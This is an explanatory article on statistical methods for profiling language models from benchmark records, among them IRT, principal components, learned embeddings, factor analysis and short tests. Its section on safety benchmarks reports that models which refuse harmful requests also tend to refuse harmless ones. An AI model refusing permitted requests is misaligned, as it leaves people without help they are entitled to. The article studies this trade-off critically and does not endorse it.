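Suppose every model above a certain ability passes a question and every model below it fails. A steeper curve always fits this pattern better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. With thousands of models, a few exceptions would almost certainly keep the estimate finite, but with a hundred, some questions will fit the pattern perfectly by luck. Because the ability estimate weights each question by its discrimination, a handful of these questions can dominate it. Estimated difficulty similarly tends towards infinity when nearly every model passes or fails a question.

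The remedy is regularisation, which penalises extreme values so that they need stronger support from the data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regularised by placing priors on the question parameters. To test the priors, they randomly split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. They then picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second.

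| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Some shrinkage is inevitable, because picking the top 25 favours values that are high partly by chance. But without regularisation, about two thirds of the apparent discrimination disappeared, which means that those values were mostly noise. Even with the priors, a quarter to a third disappeared.

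Adding more models would reduce the error in the question parameters, but slowly. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many. Testing the same model repeatedly doesn't count as adding models, and adding close relatives of a model may not help much either, since the calculation assumes that models are independent.

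Using answer probabilities instead of passes and fails is another way to make up for the shortage of models. Starting from 100 simulated models with passes and fails, adding 50 models with answer probabilities improved the question estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with passes and fails. That advantage depends on the probabilities being less noisy, which was a design choice in the simulation.

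Some questions separate the available models so poorly that no method can learn much from them. In the MMLU fits, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions had a discrimination of exactly zero, compared with 5 of the 193 on government and politics. The typical difficulty of the remaining mathematics questions was more than two standard deviations above the average model's ability. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the same questions might separate stronger models well.

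### Principal components

The formula above puts all models on a single line, from weak to strong. The next section covers whether one line is enough, but some methods don't assume that it is. Principal component analysis looks for the main patterns in how models differ, without specifying them in advance.

The toy table from the first section, with its four models and eight questions, is small enough to show each step.

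The first step is to subtract each question's pass rate from every entry in its column, where a pass is 1 and a fail is 0. Half the models passed Q6, so Birch's pass becomes +0.5 and Cedar's fail becomes −0.5. Q1 and Q4 become columns of zeros because every model got the same result on them.

The next step is to find question weights that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. The squares of the weights must sum to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the differences. Each model's total is its value on the first component.

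The second component is the set of weights that spreads the models out as much as possible while keeping its totals uncorrelated with the first component's. Further components work the same way.

| Model | Score | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 87.5% | −0.49 | 0.92 |
| Birch | 50% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Cedar | 50% | −1.34 | −0.55 |
| Elm | 37.5% | 0.85 | −0.55 |

The first component accounts for 68% of the variation in the table. Its weights are positive on Q2, Q5 and Q6 and negative on Q3, Q7 and Q8, so it measures which kind of question a model passes. (Flipping all the signs would give an equivalent component.) Birch and Cedar are now far apart, while Elm is right beside Birch. The second component accounts for another 27%. Its weights are positive on all six questions, so it is more like an overall score.

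Two numbers per model therefore preserve 95% of the variation, but this is a modest result because three are always enough to preserve all the variation among four models.

The compression can also be reversed to predict Birch's result on a question, by multiplying its two values by the question's weights and adding the pass rate. The prediction is 0.77 for Q6, which Birch passed, and 0.06 for Q3, which it failed. Both are sensible, but the prediction for Q2 is 1.17, which can't be a probability. Principal component analysis treats 1s and 0s like any other measurements, such as heights, so its predictions can fall below 0 or above 1, whereas IRT's sigmoid keeps predictions between 0 and 1.

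Missing answers are a bigger practical problem. The basic method requires a complete table, so it has no obvious way to handle a new model that has answered only two questions. Researchers can keep the question weights fixed and find the component values that best fit the answers they have.

### Learning vectors from the question's text

IRT and principal components use only the record of which models passed a question, not its wording, so they provide no information about a question that no model has answered yet.

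EmbedLLM, the system that introduced the idea of learned embeddings for whole language models, fills that gap. Zhuang and colleagues train it as follows:

1. Every model gets a list of numbers, its vector, which training will adjust.
2. A separate text encoder turns each question into an embedding of 768 numbers. A trainable layer converts this to the same length as the model vectors.
3. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, takes a weighted sum and applies the sigmoid. The result is its predicted probability that the model passes the question.
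4. Training compares that probability with the real pass or fail and adjusts the model vectors, the layer and the weights to reduce the error, over all the pairs of models and questions.

As a formula, leaving out minor constants,

$$P(Y_{mq} = 1) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (v_m \odot W u_q)\big)$$

where $v_m$ is the model's vector, $u_q$ is the encoded question, $W$ is the trainable layer, $w$ holds the weights and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

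This is closer to IRT than it looks. Multiplying out $a(\theta - b)$ gives $a\theta - ab$. The first term is a number for the model times a number for the question, and the second depends only on the question. EmbedLLM adds up many products like the first term. One entry in the vectors might end up mattering mainly for medical questions and another for arithmetic, although nobody labels them that way.

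Zhuang and colleagues tested EmbedLLM on questions it hadn't seen in training, for models whose results on other questions it had been trained on. It predicted 74.1% of passes and fails correctly. A nearest-neighbour method, which looks up how the same model did on the most similar questions, got 71.5%. EmbedLLM reached 73.3% with only 5,000 training questions, and another 24,000 added less than a percentage point.

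As a harder test, Zhuang and colleagues used the vectors to predict models' scores on a benchmark that was missing from training. They left out each of their ten benchmarks in turn, trained the vectors on the other nine, and repeated the prediction with 100 random splits of the models. On seven benchmarks, including MMLU, the predicted and real rankings were significantly related in at least 93 of the 100 splits. On GPQA, ASDiv and SocialQA, they were significantly related in only 10, 6 and 3 splits, and chance alone would produce about five.

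Most models did similarly badly on SocialQA, so there was little difference between them to predict. Adding other benchmarks to the training data made the predictions for GPQA worse. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that success on simpler questions doesn't carry over to very hard ones. Many of these models may also have been close to guessing on GPQA, in which case the differences between their scores were largely luck.

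EmbedLLM's main practical weakness is that it stores one vector per model, so adding a model requires retraining. LOCUS (Shivam Patel, William Cocke and Gauri Joshi, 2026) addresses this with a network that computes a model's vector from a list of questions and whether the model passed each one. A new model only needs to answer a few questions, with no retraining.

### Can these profiles predict anything besides correctness?

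People choose models for many reasons besides accuracy, such as how long their answers are or how often they refuse. In *From the Zoo to the BULLPEN* (October 2026), Ro, Cui and Abbasi-Asl tested how much information about these traits a correctness record contains. They also built their own profiles, called BULLPEN, which can use the text of a model's answers. That text has to be collected anyway to mark the answers, but the earlier correctness methods then discard it.

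The study covers 260 models with downloadable weights, most with 13 billion parameters or fewer. The pool available for building profiles has 24,118 questions from the EmbedLLM collection, but only 104 models answered all of them. The other 156 answered a smaller subset, so the main comparison of all 260 models uses only 900 questions from the pool.

Ro and colleagues assembled 20 new tasks, each of which involves predicting a property of a model from its profile. Nine concern behavior and style, including answer length, hedging phrases such as "I think", refusals, and how much of a model's rating from human voters comes from length and formatting. The other eleven concern where a model comes from and how people use it, including its family, license, release date and number of downloads.

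For each task, they fitted a simple predictor on some of the models and tested it on the rest, without splitting any organization's models between the two groups. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, then subtracted the score obtained with random vectors of the same length. To build the answer-text profile, they used a text encoder to turn each of a model's answers into a vector of 768 numbers, then averaged the vectors.

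The table gives the results for the 20 new tasks and for 26 established ones about competence and human preference. The entries marked ≈ are derived from the averages that Ro and colleagues give for all 46 tasks, and could be off by about 0.01. JE-IRT is related to IRT but also uses the question's text.

| Profile | Information used | 20 new tasks | 26 established tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate score | correctness | 0.27 | ≈0.59 |
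| IRT ability | correctness | 0.27 | ≈0.61 |
| 32 principal components | correctness | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| LOCUS | correctness, question text | 0.27 | ≈0.59 |
| EmbedLLM | correctness, question text | 0.33 | ≈0.59 |
| JE-IRT | correctness, question text | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| BULLPEN, answers only | answer text | 0.48 | ≈0.44 |
| BULLPEN, combined | all three | 0.43 | 0.55 |

On the new tasks, 32 numbers computed from the correctness records did no better on average than the score alone. Adding the question's text helped a bit, and JE-IRT reached 0.35. That tied it with LLM DNA, which uses only answer text, for the best result of any earlier method. BULLPEN's answer-text profile reached 0.48.

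The principal components and the score tie at 0.27 overall partly because the average hides opposite results on two groups of tasks. On four tasks about a model's identity and lineage, the components averaged 0.27 and the score only 0.13. The pattern of passes therefore contains information about where a model comes from, which fits the earlier finding that models from the same family share mistakes. On four tasks about how style affects ratings, the components averaged 0.34 and the score 0.57.

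Profiles built from answer text most clearly outperformed those built from correctness on answer length (0.80 versus 0.30), refusal rate (0.31 versus 0.02), and recognizing a model by its writing (0.22 versus 0.02). These advantages are unsurprising, since a model's answers to some questions reveal, for example, how long its answers to others will be. When Ro and colleagues gave the answer-text profile another model's answers, its performance fell to about zero, so the gain comes from each model's own writing.

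The results on refusal are also less reliable than the averages suggest, because they rest on only two tasks. Principal components from 900 questions scored 0.02 on these tasks, but components from 400 of the same questions scored 0.36. BULLPEN's combination of correctness and question text scored 0.42, close to the 0.46 from answer text. A refusal normally counts as a fail, so a tendency to refuse certain kinds of questions could affect which questions a model fails. These results therefore don't show that a correctness record contains no information about refusals.

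The provenance tasks may also have a leak. The test kept each organization's models together, but different organizations often build on the same base model, and the test did not keep all of a base model's descendants together. Some of the apparent skill at identifying a model's family might come from having seen closely related models.

### Where correctness does better

As expected, the order changes on the established tasks, which include predicting scores on other benchmarks, choosing the best model for each question and predicting ratings from human voters. JE-IRT leads with 0.65, and the answer-text profile drops to about 0.44.

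But the aggregate score also does very well here, at about 0.59, which is level with EmbedLLM and LOCUS and well ahead of the 32 principal components. On the five tasks about human and automated preferences, it averaged 0.71, slightly above JE-IRT and the IRT ability at 0.69. Over all 46 tasks, the principal components averaged 0.06 below the score, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to +0.02. That isn't firm evidence that the components are worse than the score, but they show no sign of improving on it.

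The 32 numbers from a record can do worse than its average, probably because the predictor has to learn which of the 32 matter from few examples. Only 42 of the 260 models have a rating from LMArena, the site where people vote on models' answers. With the average, the predictor has the most useful number from the start. Many of the established tasks also amount to predicting one overall score from another, so the pattern of right and wrong answers can add little.

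The pattern helps more when the task concerns particular questions. On tasks based on held-out questions from the same collection, which include predicting individual passes and fails, the score averaged 0.50, the principal components and the IRT ability 0.55, and EmbedLLM and JE-IRT 0.60. These results are the study's best evidence that a record contains useful information about competence that its average leaves out. The gain is not huge, and most of it required the text of the questions as well as the record.

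The comparison may be a little unfair to the older systems. Ro and colleagues retrained all of them on the 900 questions, but EmbedLLM was designed for a far larger set, and LOCUS for more reference questions than it was given. Ro and colleagues checked several of their other changes and found no sign that these had worsened the older systems' results.

Combining all three kinds of information gave a compromise, with scores of 0.43 on the new tasks and 0.55 on the established ones. Averaged over all 46 tasks, the combined profile scored 0.50 and JE-IRT scored 0.52, which is practically a tie. Of the 31 tasks that allowed a proper test, none clearly needed both correctness and answer text. For a single purpose, choosing the right source of information seems better than combining all three.

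### Profiles from 400 questions

Ro and colleagues also tested the profiles using only 400 questions per model, chosen because they separate strong models from weak ones. They used the 104 models that had answered the whole pool. The table shows how much of its full-pool performance each profile kept.

| Profile | 400 questions | 900 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer text | 102% | 100% | 100% |
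| Correctness and answer text | 99% | 99% | 101% |
| All three | 91% | 101% | 100% |
| Principal components of correctness | 83% | 90% | 98% |

Running the 400 questions takes 1.3% of the computing needed for all 24,118. The answer-text profile performs as well with these 400 as with all of them, while the correctness profile needs about 2,000 to get close to its full performance. This makes sense because a paragraph of text contains much more information than a 1 or 0 for correctness.

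This test was easier than the main one because the method for building the profiles had already used data from every model, and only the final predictors were tested on new ones. The stricter test with all 260 models started with 900 questions instead of 24,118. Cutting the 900 to 400 lowered the average on the 20 new tasks by only 0.01, both for answer text and for the principal components.

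## Is one ability number enough, or does the record show separate skills?

The IRT formula in the previous section gives each model a single ability. That makes sense only if a model that does better than others at chemistry usually does better at law too, and there is some evidence that language models follow this pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so the subject of a test makes surprisingly little difference to which models do well on it.

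### How factor analysis works

Psychologists have argued about the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on very different ones. They mainly study it with factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations between tests.

A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. For example, three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 should have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. In practice, researchers start from the correlations and search for the loadings that best reproduce them.

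Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance that the factor explains. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 36%, so the factor explains 60% of the variance overall. The other 40% is specific to the individual tests, and some of it is noise. Principal component analysis doesn't separate out this part, so its percentages tend to be higher.

One factor can't explain every pattern of correlations. Suppose two coding tests correlate at 0.8, as do two poetry tests, but coding and poetry results are unrelated. These data need two factors, because a single factor that loads on all four tests predicts a link between coding and poetry that doesn't exist, while one that loads only on the coding tests leaves the link between the poetry tests unexplained. In real data the number of factors is less obvious, so researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is stronger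 than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

### One factor or several?

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that all 28 correlations between eight benchmarks were positive, averaging 0.82. The first principal component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test batteries, but it accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 language models' scores on five benchmarks.

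These percentages partly reflect which models are in the pool. If a pool runs from weak 2023 models to the best of 2025, almost any two tests will seem to measure the same thing. Differences in model size have a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) studied 19 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, so size leaves most of the correlation unexplained.

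Kearns also found a dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and suspected that it mostly reflected model size. When the analysis included size and an S-shaped link between ability and score, two large factors replaced it, explaining 41% and 36%. Using the S-shaped link without size gave nearly the same two factors, so the link seems to account for most of the change. The number of large factors can therefore depend on how researchers convert scores into abilities.

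The general factor might also be weakening. Krakauer reports that the first component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. This is weak evidence because the later group had only four models, and random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give the first component about 60%.

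Other studies have found more factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, which it called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, since factor analysis can't find an ability that none of the tests requires.

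The two sides may also disagree less than it seems. Suppose two maths tests and two language tests each load 0.9 on their own skill, and the two skills correlate at 0.6. Tests of the same skill then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and tests of different skills at 0.81 × 0.6 ≈ 0.49.

A general factor and an unrelated second factor can also describe the same tests. All four tests load 0.805 on the general factor, while the maths tests load +0.402 and the language tests −0.402 on the second. Tests of the same skill then correlate at 0.805² + 0.402² ≈ 0.81, and tests of different skills at 0.805² − 0.402² ≈ 0.49, the same as before. One researcher could report a general factor that explains 65% of the variance, another could report two distinct skills, and no amount of extra data on these four tests would settle the disagreement.

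Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) fitted factor models to language models' scores on 12 tests. A one-factor model fitted poorly, as did a two-factor model, whose factors correlated at 0.78. The final factor model had a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance and a weaker, narrower factor beneath it.

### What an average safety score hides

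On capability benchmarks, models that do well on one test at least tend to do well on the rest. Safety benchmarks are different. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested on eight of them, 134 had a valid result for every question. The researchers fitted IRT to each benchmark separately, so each model had eight abilities, and then ran a factor analysis on those abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They settled on three:

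| Name given to the factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both score models higher for refusing harmful requests, and abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard scores models higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Ability on it has correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on the other two, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

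An average safety score hides this trade-off. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless ones. A program that refused every request would be useless, but it would average 83% over those six. A model that refused 80% of the harmful requests and answered 80% of the harmless ones would average only 80%.

Across all eight benchmarks, the average correlation between two sets of abilities is just 0.10. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard makes the refusal tests agree, but the result then measures strictness, and a high value isn't necessarily good. A combined safety score depends on how many wrongly refused requests are considered as bad as one harmful answer, and a plain average sets that number without anyone choosing it.

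There is strong evidence here for more than one factor, but weaker evidence for exactly three. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't settle which number is right. The third factor, "contextual harm", may also partly reflect how models word their refusals, because AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that mark responses by matching strings of text.

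Even a single safety benchmark can test more than one ability. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench questions, which are either direct harmful requests, harmful requests embedded in a longer context, or requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. They hid a fifth of the results and tested how well different versions of IRT predicted them. The best version with one ability gave the real outcomes a typical probability of 72%, compared with 77% for a version with a separate ability for each kind of question.

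Copyright questions stood out most. Ability on them correlated at 0.45 with ability on direct requests and 0.60 with ability on requests in context, while the latter two correlated at 0.79 with each other. This makes sense because a model can reproduce a song only if it has memorized the lyrics, regardless of how it responds to harmful requests. Without the copyright questions, separating the other two kinds raised the typical probability only from about 75% to 76%.

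The mixture also distorts comparisons between developers. After Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on overall ability, 13 questions still favoured one company or the other. When they matched the models separately on each kind of question, only one question still did. The finer matching could have hidden real differences, so this doesn't prove that the companies' models behave alike.

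### Eight subjects in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam sorts its questions into eight subjects. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested whether those subjects correspond to separate abilities. Their Stanford project used 29 models and 428 multiple-choice questions without images, after dropping 85 questions that every model failed.

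When principal component analysis placed questions according to which models passed them, the subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the first three components. In the four subjects with at least 50 questions, models' ability in the subject correlated with their overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the questions measure a single general reasoning factor.

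The paper's main evidence for a single ability is a value of 0.998 for a statistic called omega, where 1 means that one factor accounts for everything the questions have in common. This value provides almost no support, because it uses loadings from an IRT fit that already assumed a single ability, and because omega rises with the number of questions. If all 428 questions had a weak loading of 0.3, omega would still be about 0.98.

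The 3.5% is more informative, but it only shows that the eight subject labels don't describe how these models differ, and some other grouping might. The average pass rate was 17% on questions with 2 to 21 options, so lucky guesses probably account for many of the passes and could blur real differences in skill. Sharma and colleagues also had too few models, 29, to run the standard test, which specifies the factors in advance and checks how well they fit. Their results give good reason to distrust the exam's subject scores as a guide to separate skills, but they don't establish that the exam measures only one skill.

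### When weaker models pass and stronger models fail

If models differ only in a single ability number and discriminations are positive, the abler of two models is at least as likely to pass any given question. *A Geometric Lens on LLM Abilities Through Joint Embedding Item Response Theory* (Yao, Jarvis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the EmbedLLM collection. It fitted the usual formula but allowed negative discriminations, which mean that weaker models are more likely to pass. Many questions had negative discriminations, and many others had discriminations close to zero. On two maths benchmarks, stronger models also routinely failed questions that weaker ones passed.

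The second finding is weaker evidence against the single-ability view than it looks, because IRT models only the probability of a correct answer. If a strong model has a 90% chance on each question and a weak one has 50%, then on about 5% of questions the weak model will be right and the strong one wrong by luck. Negative discriminations can come from wrong answer keys, which penalize the models that get the question right. Unstable fitting may also have contributed, since the fitted curves predicted nearly unanimous results on 1,275 of 3,000 questions, when only 80 were unanimous.

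Yao and colleagues replace the single ability with JE-IRT, the method that led on established tasks in the previous section's comparison. Like EmbedLLM, it gives each model a vector $v_m$ and turns each question's wording into a vector $q$, but it combines them differently:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\left(\frac{v_m \cdot q}{\lVert q \rVert} - \lVert q \rVert\right)$$

The direction of $q$ represents what the question is about, and its length $\lVert q \rVert$ represents the difficulty. The fraction measures how far the model's vector extends in that direction, so it acts as the model's ability on that kind of question.

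Suppose an algebra question has the vector (2, 0) and a law question has (0, 2). A model at (3, 1) has an ability of 3 on the algebra question and 1 on the law question. After subtracting the difficulty of 2, its probability of answering correctly is 73% on algebra and 27% on law. A model at (1, 3) has a 27% chance on algebra and 73% on law, so neither model is better overall.

JE-IRT predicted passes and fails better with 16 numbers per model than EmbedLLM did with 252. Its accuracy peaked at around 256 numbers, so the extra numbers carry some information. When Yao and colleagues clustered the question vectors, the clusters only partly matched human-defined subjects, which fits the result from Humanity's Last Exam.

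### How skills get names

Neither factor analysis nor JE-IRT produces the word "algebra". To get named skills, researchers can start with a skill table, usually called a Q-matrix, which lists the skills that each question needs. Here is one for three questions:

| Question | Algebra | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q2 | 0 | 1 |
| Q3 | 1 | 1 |

A cognitive diagnosis model is a statistical method that treats each skill as something a test-taker either has or lacks. In a common version called DINA, a language model with every skill a question needs answers correctly unless it slips, while one lacking any of those skills answers correctly only by guessing. Suppose the chance of a slip is 10% and that of a lucky guess is 20% on all three questions.

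Suppose a language model passes Q1 and fails Q2 and Q3. For each of the four possible skill profiles, multiplying the three probabilities gives the probability of this record. The last column assumes that all four profiles were equally likely beforehand.

| Skills | Pass Q1 | Fail Q2 | Fail Q3 | Product | Probability of profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.128 | 18% |
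| Algebra only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.576 | 79% |
| Geometry only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 2% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 1% |

The language model probably has algebra and lacks geometry. This conclusion depends on Q2, the only question that tests geometry by itself. If a language model lacked algebra, having geometry would not change its chance of answering Q1 or Q3 correctly, so those two questions alone could not show whether it had geometry.

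Multidimensional IRT estimates a level for each skill instead of a yes or no. In its usual form, it adds up the contributions from the skills a question needs, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. With discriminations of 1 and difficulties of 0, a language model with an algebra level of 2 and a geometry level of −1 would have a σ(2 − 1) = 73% chance of answering Q3 correctly. DINA would class the same language model as lacking geometry and give it a 20% chance. The data can help choose between these rules only if enough questions need both skills.

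### Thirty-five skills in mathematics

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applied a form of multidimensional IRT to 41 models on three mathematics benchmarks. Its table has 35 skills, including areas of knowledge such as geometry and processes such as multi-step problem solving. A language model proposed the skills and filled in the table. Experts reviewed the full list of skills but spot-checked only 10% of the labels.

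The method predicted results on unseen questions fairly well. Given a random pass and a random fail from the same benchmark, it gave the pass a higher probability of passing 80–89% of the time. The figure was 77–86% when it used results on one benchmark to predict results on another.

Zhang and colleagues checked the skills by comparing the models' estimated levels in each skill with their accuracy on the questions that needed it. For 18 of the 35 skills, the correlation was above 0.7 on at least two benchmarks. Correlations were poor for skills with fewer than ten questions. The check is partly circular because the levels were estimated from the models' answers to those same questions.

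They also estimated the skills separately on each benchmark. Nineteen skills had more than ten questions on all three benchmarks, and 14 of these correlated above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. The estimates are therefore fairly stable, but a single general ability would produce the same result, because strong models would get high levels for every skill on every benchmark. A better test of separate skills is whether geometry on one benchmark correlates more strongly with geometry on another than with algebra.

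### Learning the table from data

Labelling thousands of questions by hand is expensive, and the labels may be wrong. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, developed a method at Columbia University that drafts the table from the questions' text and then corrects it using passes and fails. They applied it to 2,765 models and 903 questions from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark:

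1. A text encoder turns each question and its solution into a vector, and a clustering method groups similar ones. This gave 28 groups within the benchmark's seven official types.
2. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, summarizes what the questions in each group require. The researchers check its summary against the group's most distinctive words and give the skill a name.
3. The first draft of the table assigns each question the one skill that its group represents.
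4. The method then estimates the models' skills, the slip and guess rates, and a revised table together. It favours the draft but departs from it where the results give enough reason to.

With 28 skills there are about 268 million possible profiles, too many to compare them all as in the table above, so the method searches for one good profile per model. The revised table kept most of the draft but added skills to some questions and moved others to a different skill.

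This improves on trusting the labels blindly, because the method can override them based on the models' results. But the names still come from the text. If a "geometry" group contains the questions with the longest calculations, the method could estimate a stable skill and give it the wrong name.

### BenchMIRT

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the AI research institute Ai2, works without a skill table. It applied multidimensional IRT to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what any benchmark was meant to test. Every run of the analysis produced the same two main dimensions. One corresponded to the reasoning benchmarks and the other to most of the safety benchmarks, so Ai2 named them general reasoning and safety.

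BBQ and WMDP were exceptions. BBQ, a test of social bias that people usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. A low BBQ score may therefore mean that a model misidentified who did what in the question. WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge and rewards models for not having it, correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning, so a weak model can look safe on that benchmark because it knows little.

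HarmBench results tracked the safety dimension, except on the copyright questions. Stewart and colleagues reached a similar result with a different set of models and a different analysis, so this split is one of the better supported.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out passes and fails, compared with 70% for a method that treats a model as equally likely to pass every question in a benchmark. The second ability helped predict which questions a model would pass, but it didn't help rank models on held-out questions, where the plain average did slightly better.

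The result also depends on which benchmarks and models were included. Ai2 chose six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, so it isn't surprising that the two main dimensions were reasoning and safety. Ai2 says that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions, and that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

### A pattern among models or a mechanism inside them?

Names make factors sound more solid than they are. Maimon and colleagues had two language models name the study's eight factors based on the tasks with the highest loadings. One became "precision and fidelity" because it included both symbolic arithmetic and judging how faithful summaries are. Maimon and colleagues say the labels are only interpretations and that changing them would not affect the numbers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give a similar warning about their factor names. Their "truthfulness" factor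 includes Do-Not-Answer, a test of refusing harmful requests.

Small pools of models make it harder to tell whether two skills are separate. With 41 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.66 between two skills has a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.80, so the skills could be moderately related or close to interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues have 35 skills, which make 595 such pairs. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related and therefore not independent.

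Strengths shared by one developer's models can look like a separate skill. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, found that the first principal component of its benchmark data explained about half the variance and gave every major benchmark a positive weight. The second component was barely stronger than expected by chance. It gave positive weight to agentic tasks and negative weight to vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. The component may just reflect what the two companies chose to work on that year, rather than a distinct agentic skill.

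Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. Models might have one underlying ability that improves everything, or they might have many unrelated abilities that developers improve together because customers want models that can do everything. Either would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. Krakauer draws a parallel with human intelligence research, where a general factor can usefully summarize test scores without causing them.

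One way to check whether a single ability explains models' scores is to use tests that developers are unlikely to have trained for. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for language models. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 ordinary benchmarks, as expected if a single ability explains both. But scores on one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With so few models, neither correlation is precise.

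A more direct approach is to change one model and see which scores change. If training a model only on algebra also improved its scores in geometry and law, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism. Factor analysis of finished models can't provide this kind of evidence. The same approach applies to the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The negative correlation describes 134 models as their developers happened to train them, and it doesn't show that making a model stricter has to make it less helpful.

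## How few questions are enough to place a new model?

One general ability seems to explain most of the differences between models on many capability benchmarks. Where it does, a full run uses thousands of questions to measure roughly the same thing, which can be expensive. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of over $10,000 for testing a single model on HELM through a paid service. Developers also like to test many saved versions of a model during training, which multiplies the cost.

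A short test avoids most of this work. Researchers choose a small set of questions, usually using the source models' records. They then give those questions to the target model and predict its full score from its answers, as in the toy example with Fir.

### The random sample to beat

The simplest short test draws $n$ questions at random, without using the source models, and estimates the target model's full score $p$ as the share of those questions it passes. As with models A and B, the standard error is the square root of $p(1-p)/n$. For 50 questions and a true score of 50%, this is √(0.25/50) ≈ 0.071, or about 7 points, so the model would score between 36% and 64% on most such tests.

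| Random questions | Standard error at a score of 50% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points |

The size of the full benchmark hardly affects the error of a score estimated from a random sample, as long as the sample is a small part of the benchmark. On MMLU, using 400 random questions instead of all of the roughly 14,000 is a 97% reduction and still gives a standard error of only 2.5 points. So when a paper reports a reduction of 97% or 99%, the relevant measure is how much better its method does than a random sample of the same size.

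### Questions that stand in for others

In *Anchor Points*, Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) noticed that many pairs of questions have correlated results across models, so asking both is redundant. Their method groups such questions and asks only the most typical one from each group, called an anchor. They weight each anchor by its group's share of the benchmark.

The original version groups questions by how confident the source models are in the correct answer. Maia Polo and colleagues adapted it to use passes and fails. In the toy table, Q3, Q7 and Q8 have identical columns, so they form one group and Q3 can represent all three. Q1, Q2, Q5 and Q6 have similar columns, and none is more typical than Q2, so Q2 can represent that group. Q4, which every model fails, is in a group of its own.

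| Model | Q2 (weight 4/8) | Q3 (weight 3/8) | Q4 (weight 1/8) | Estimate | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 1 | 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Birch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Cedar | 0 | 1 | 0 | 37.5% | 50% |
| Elm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 37.5% |

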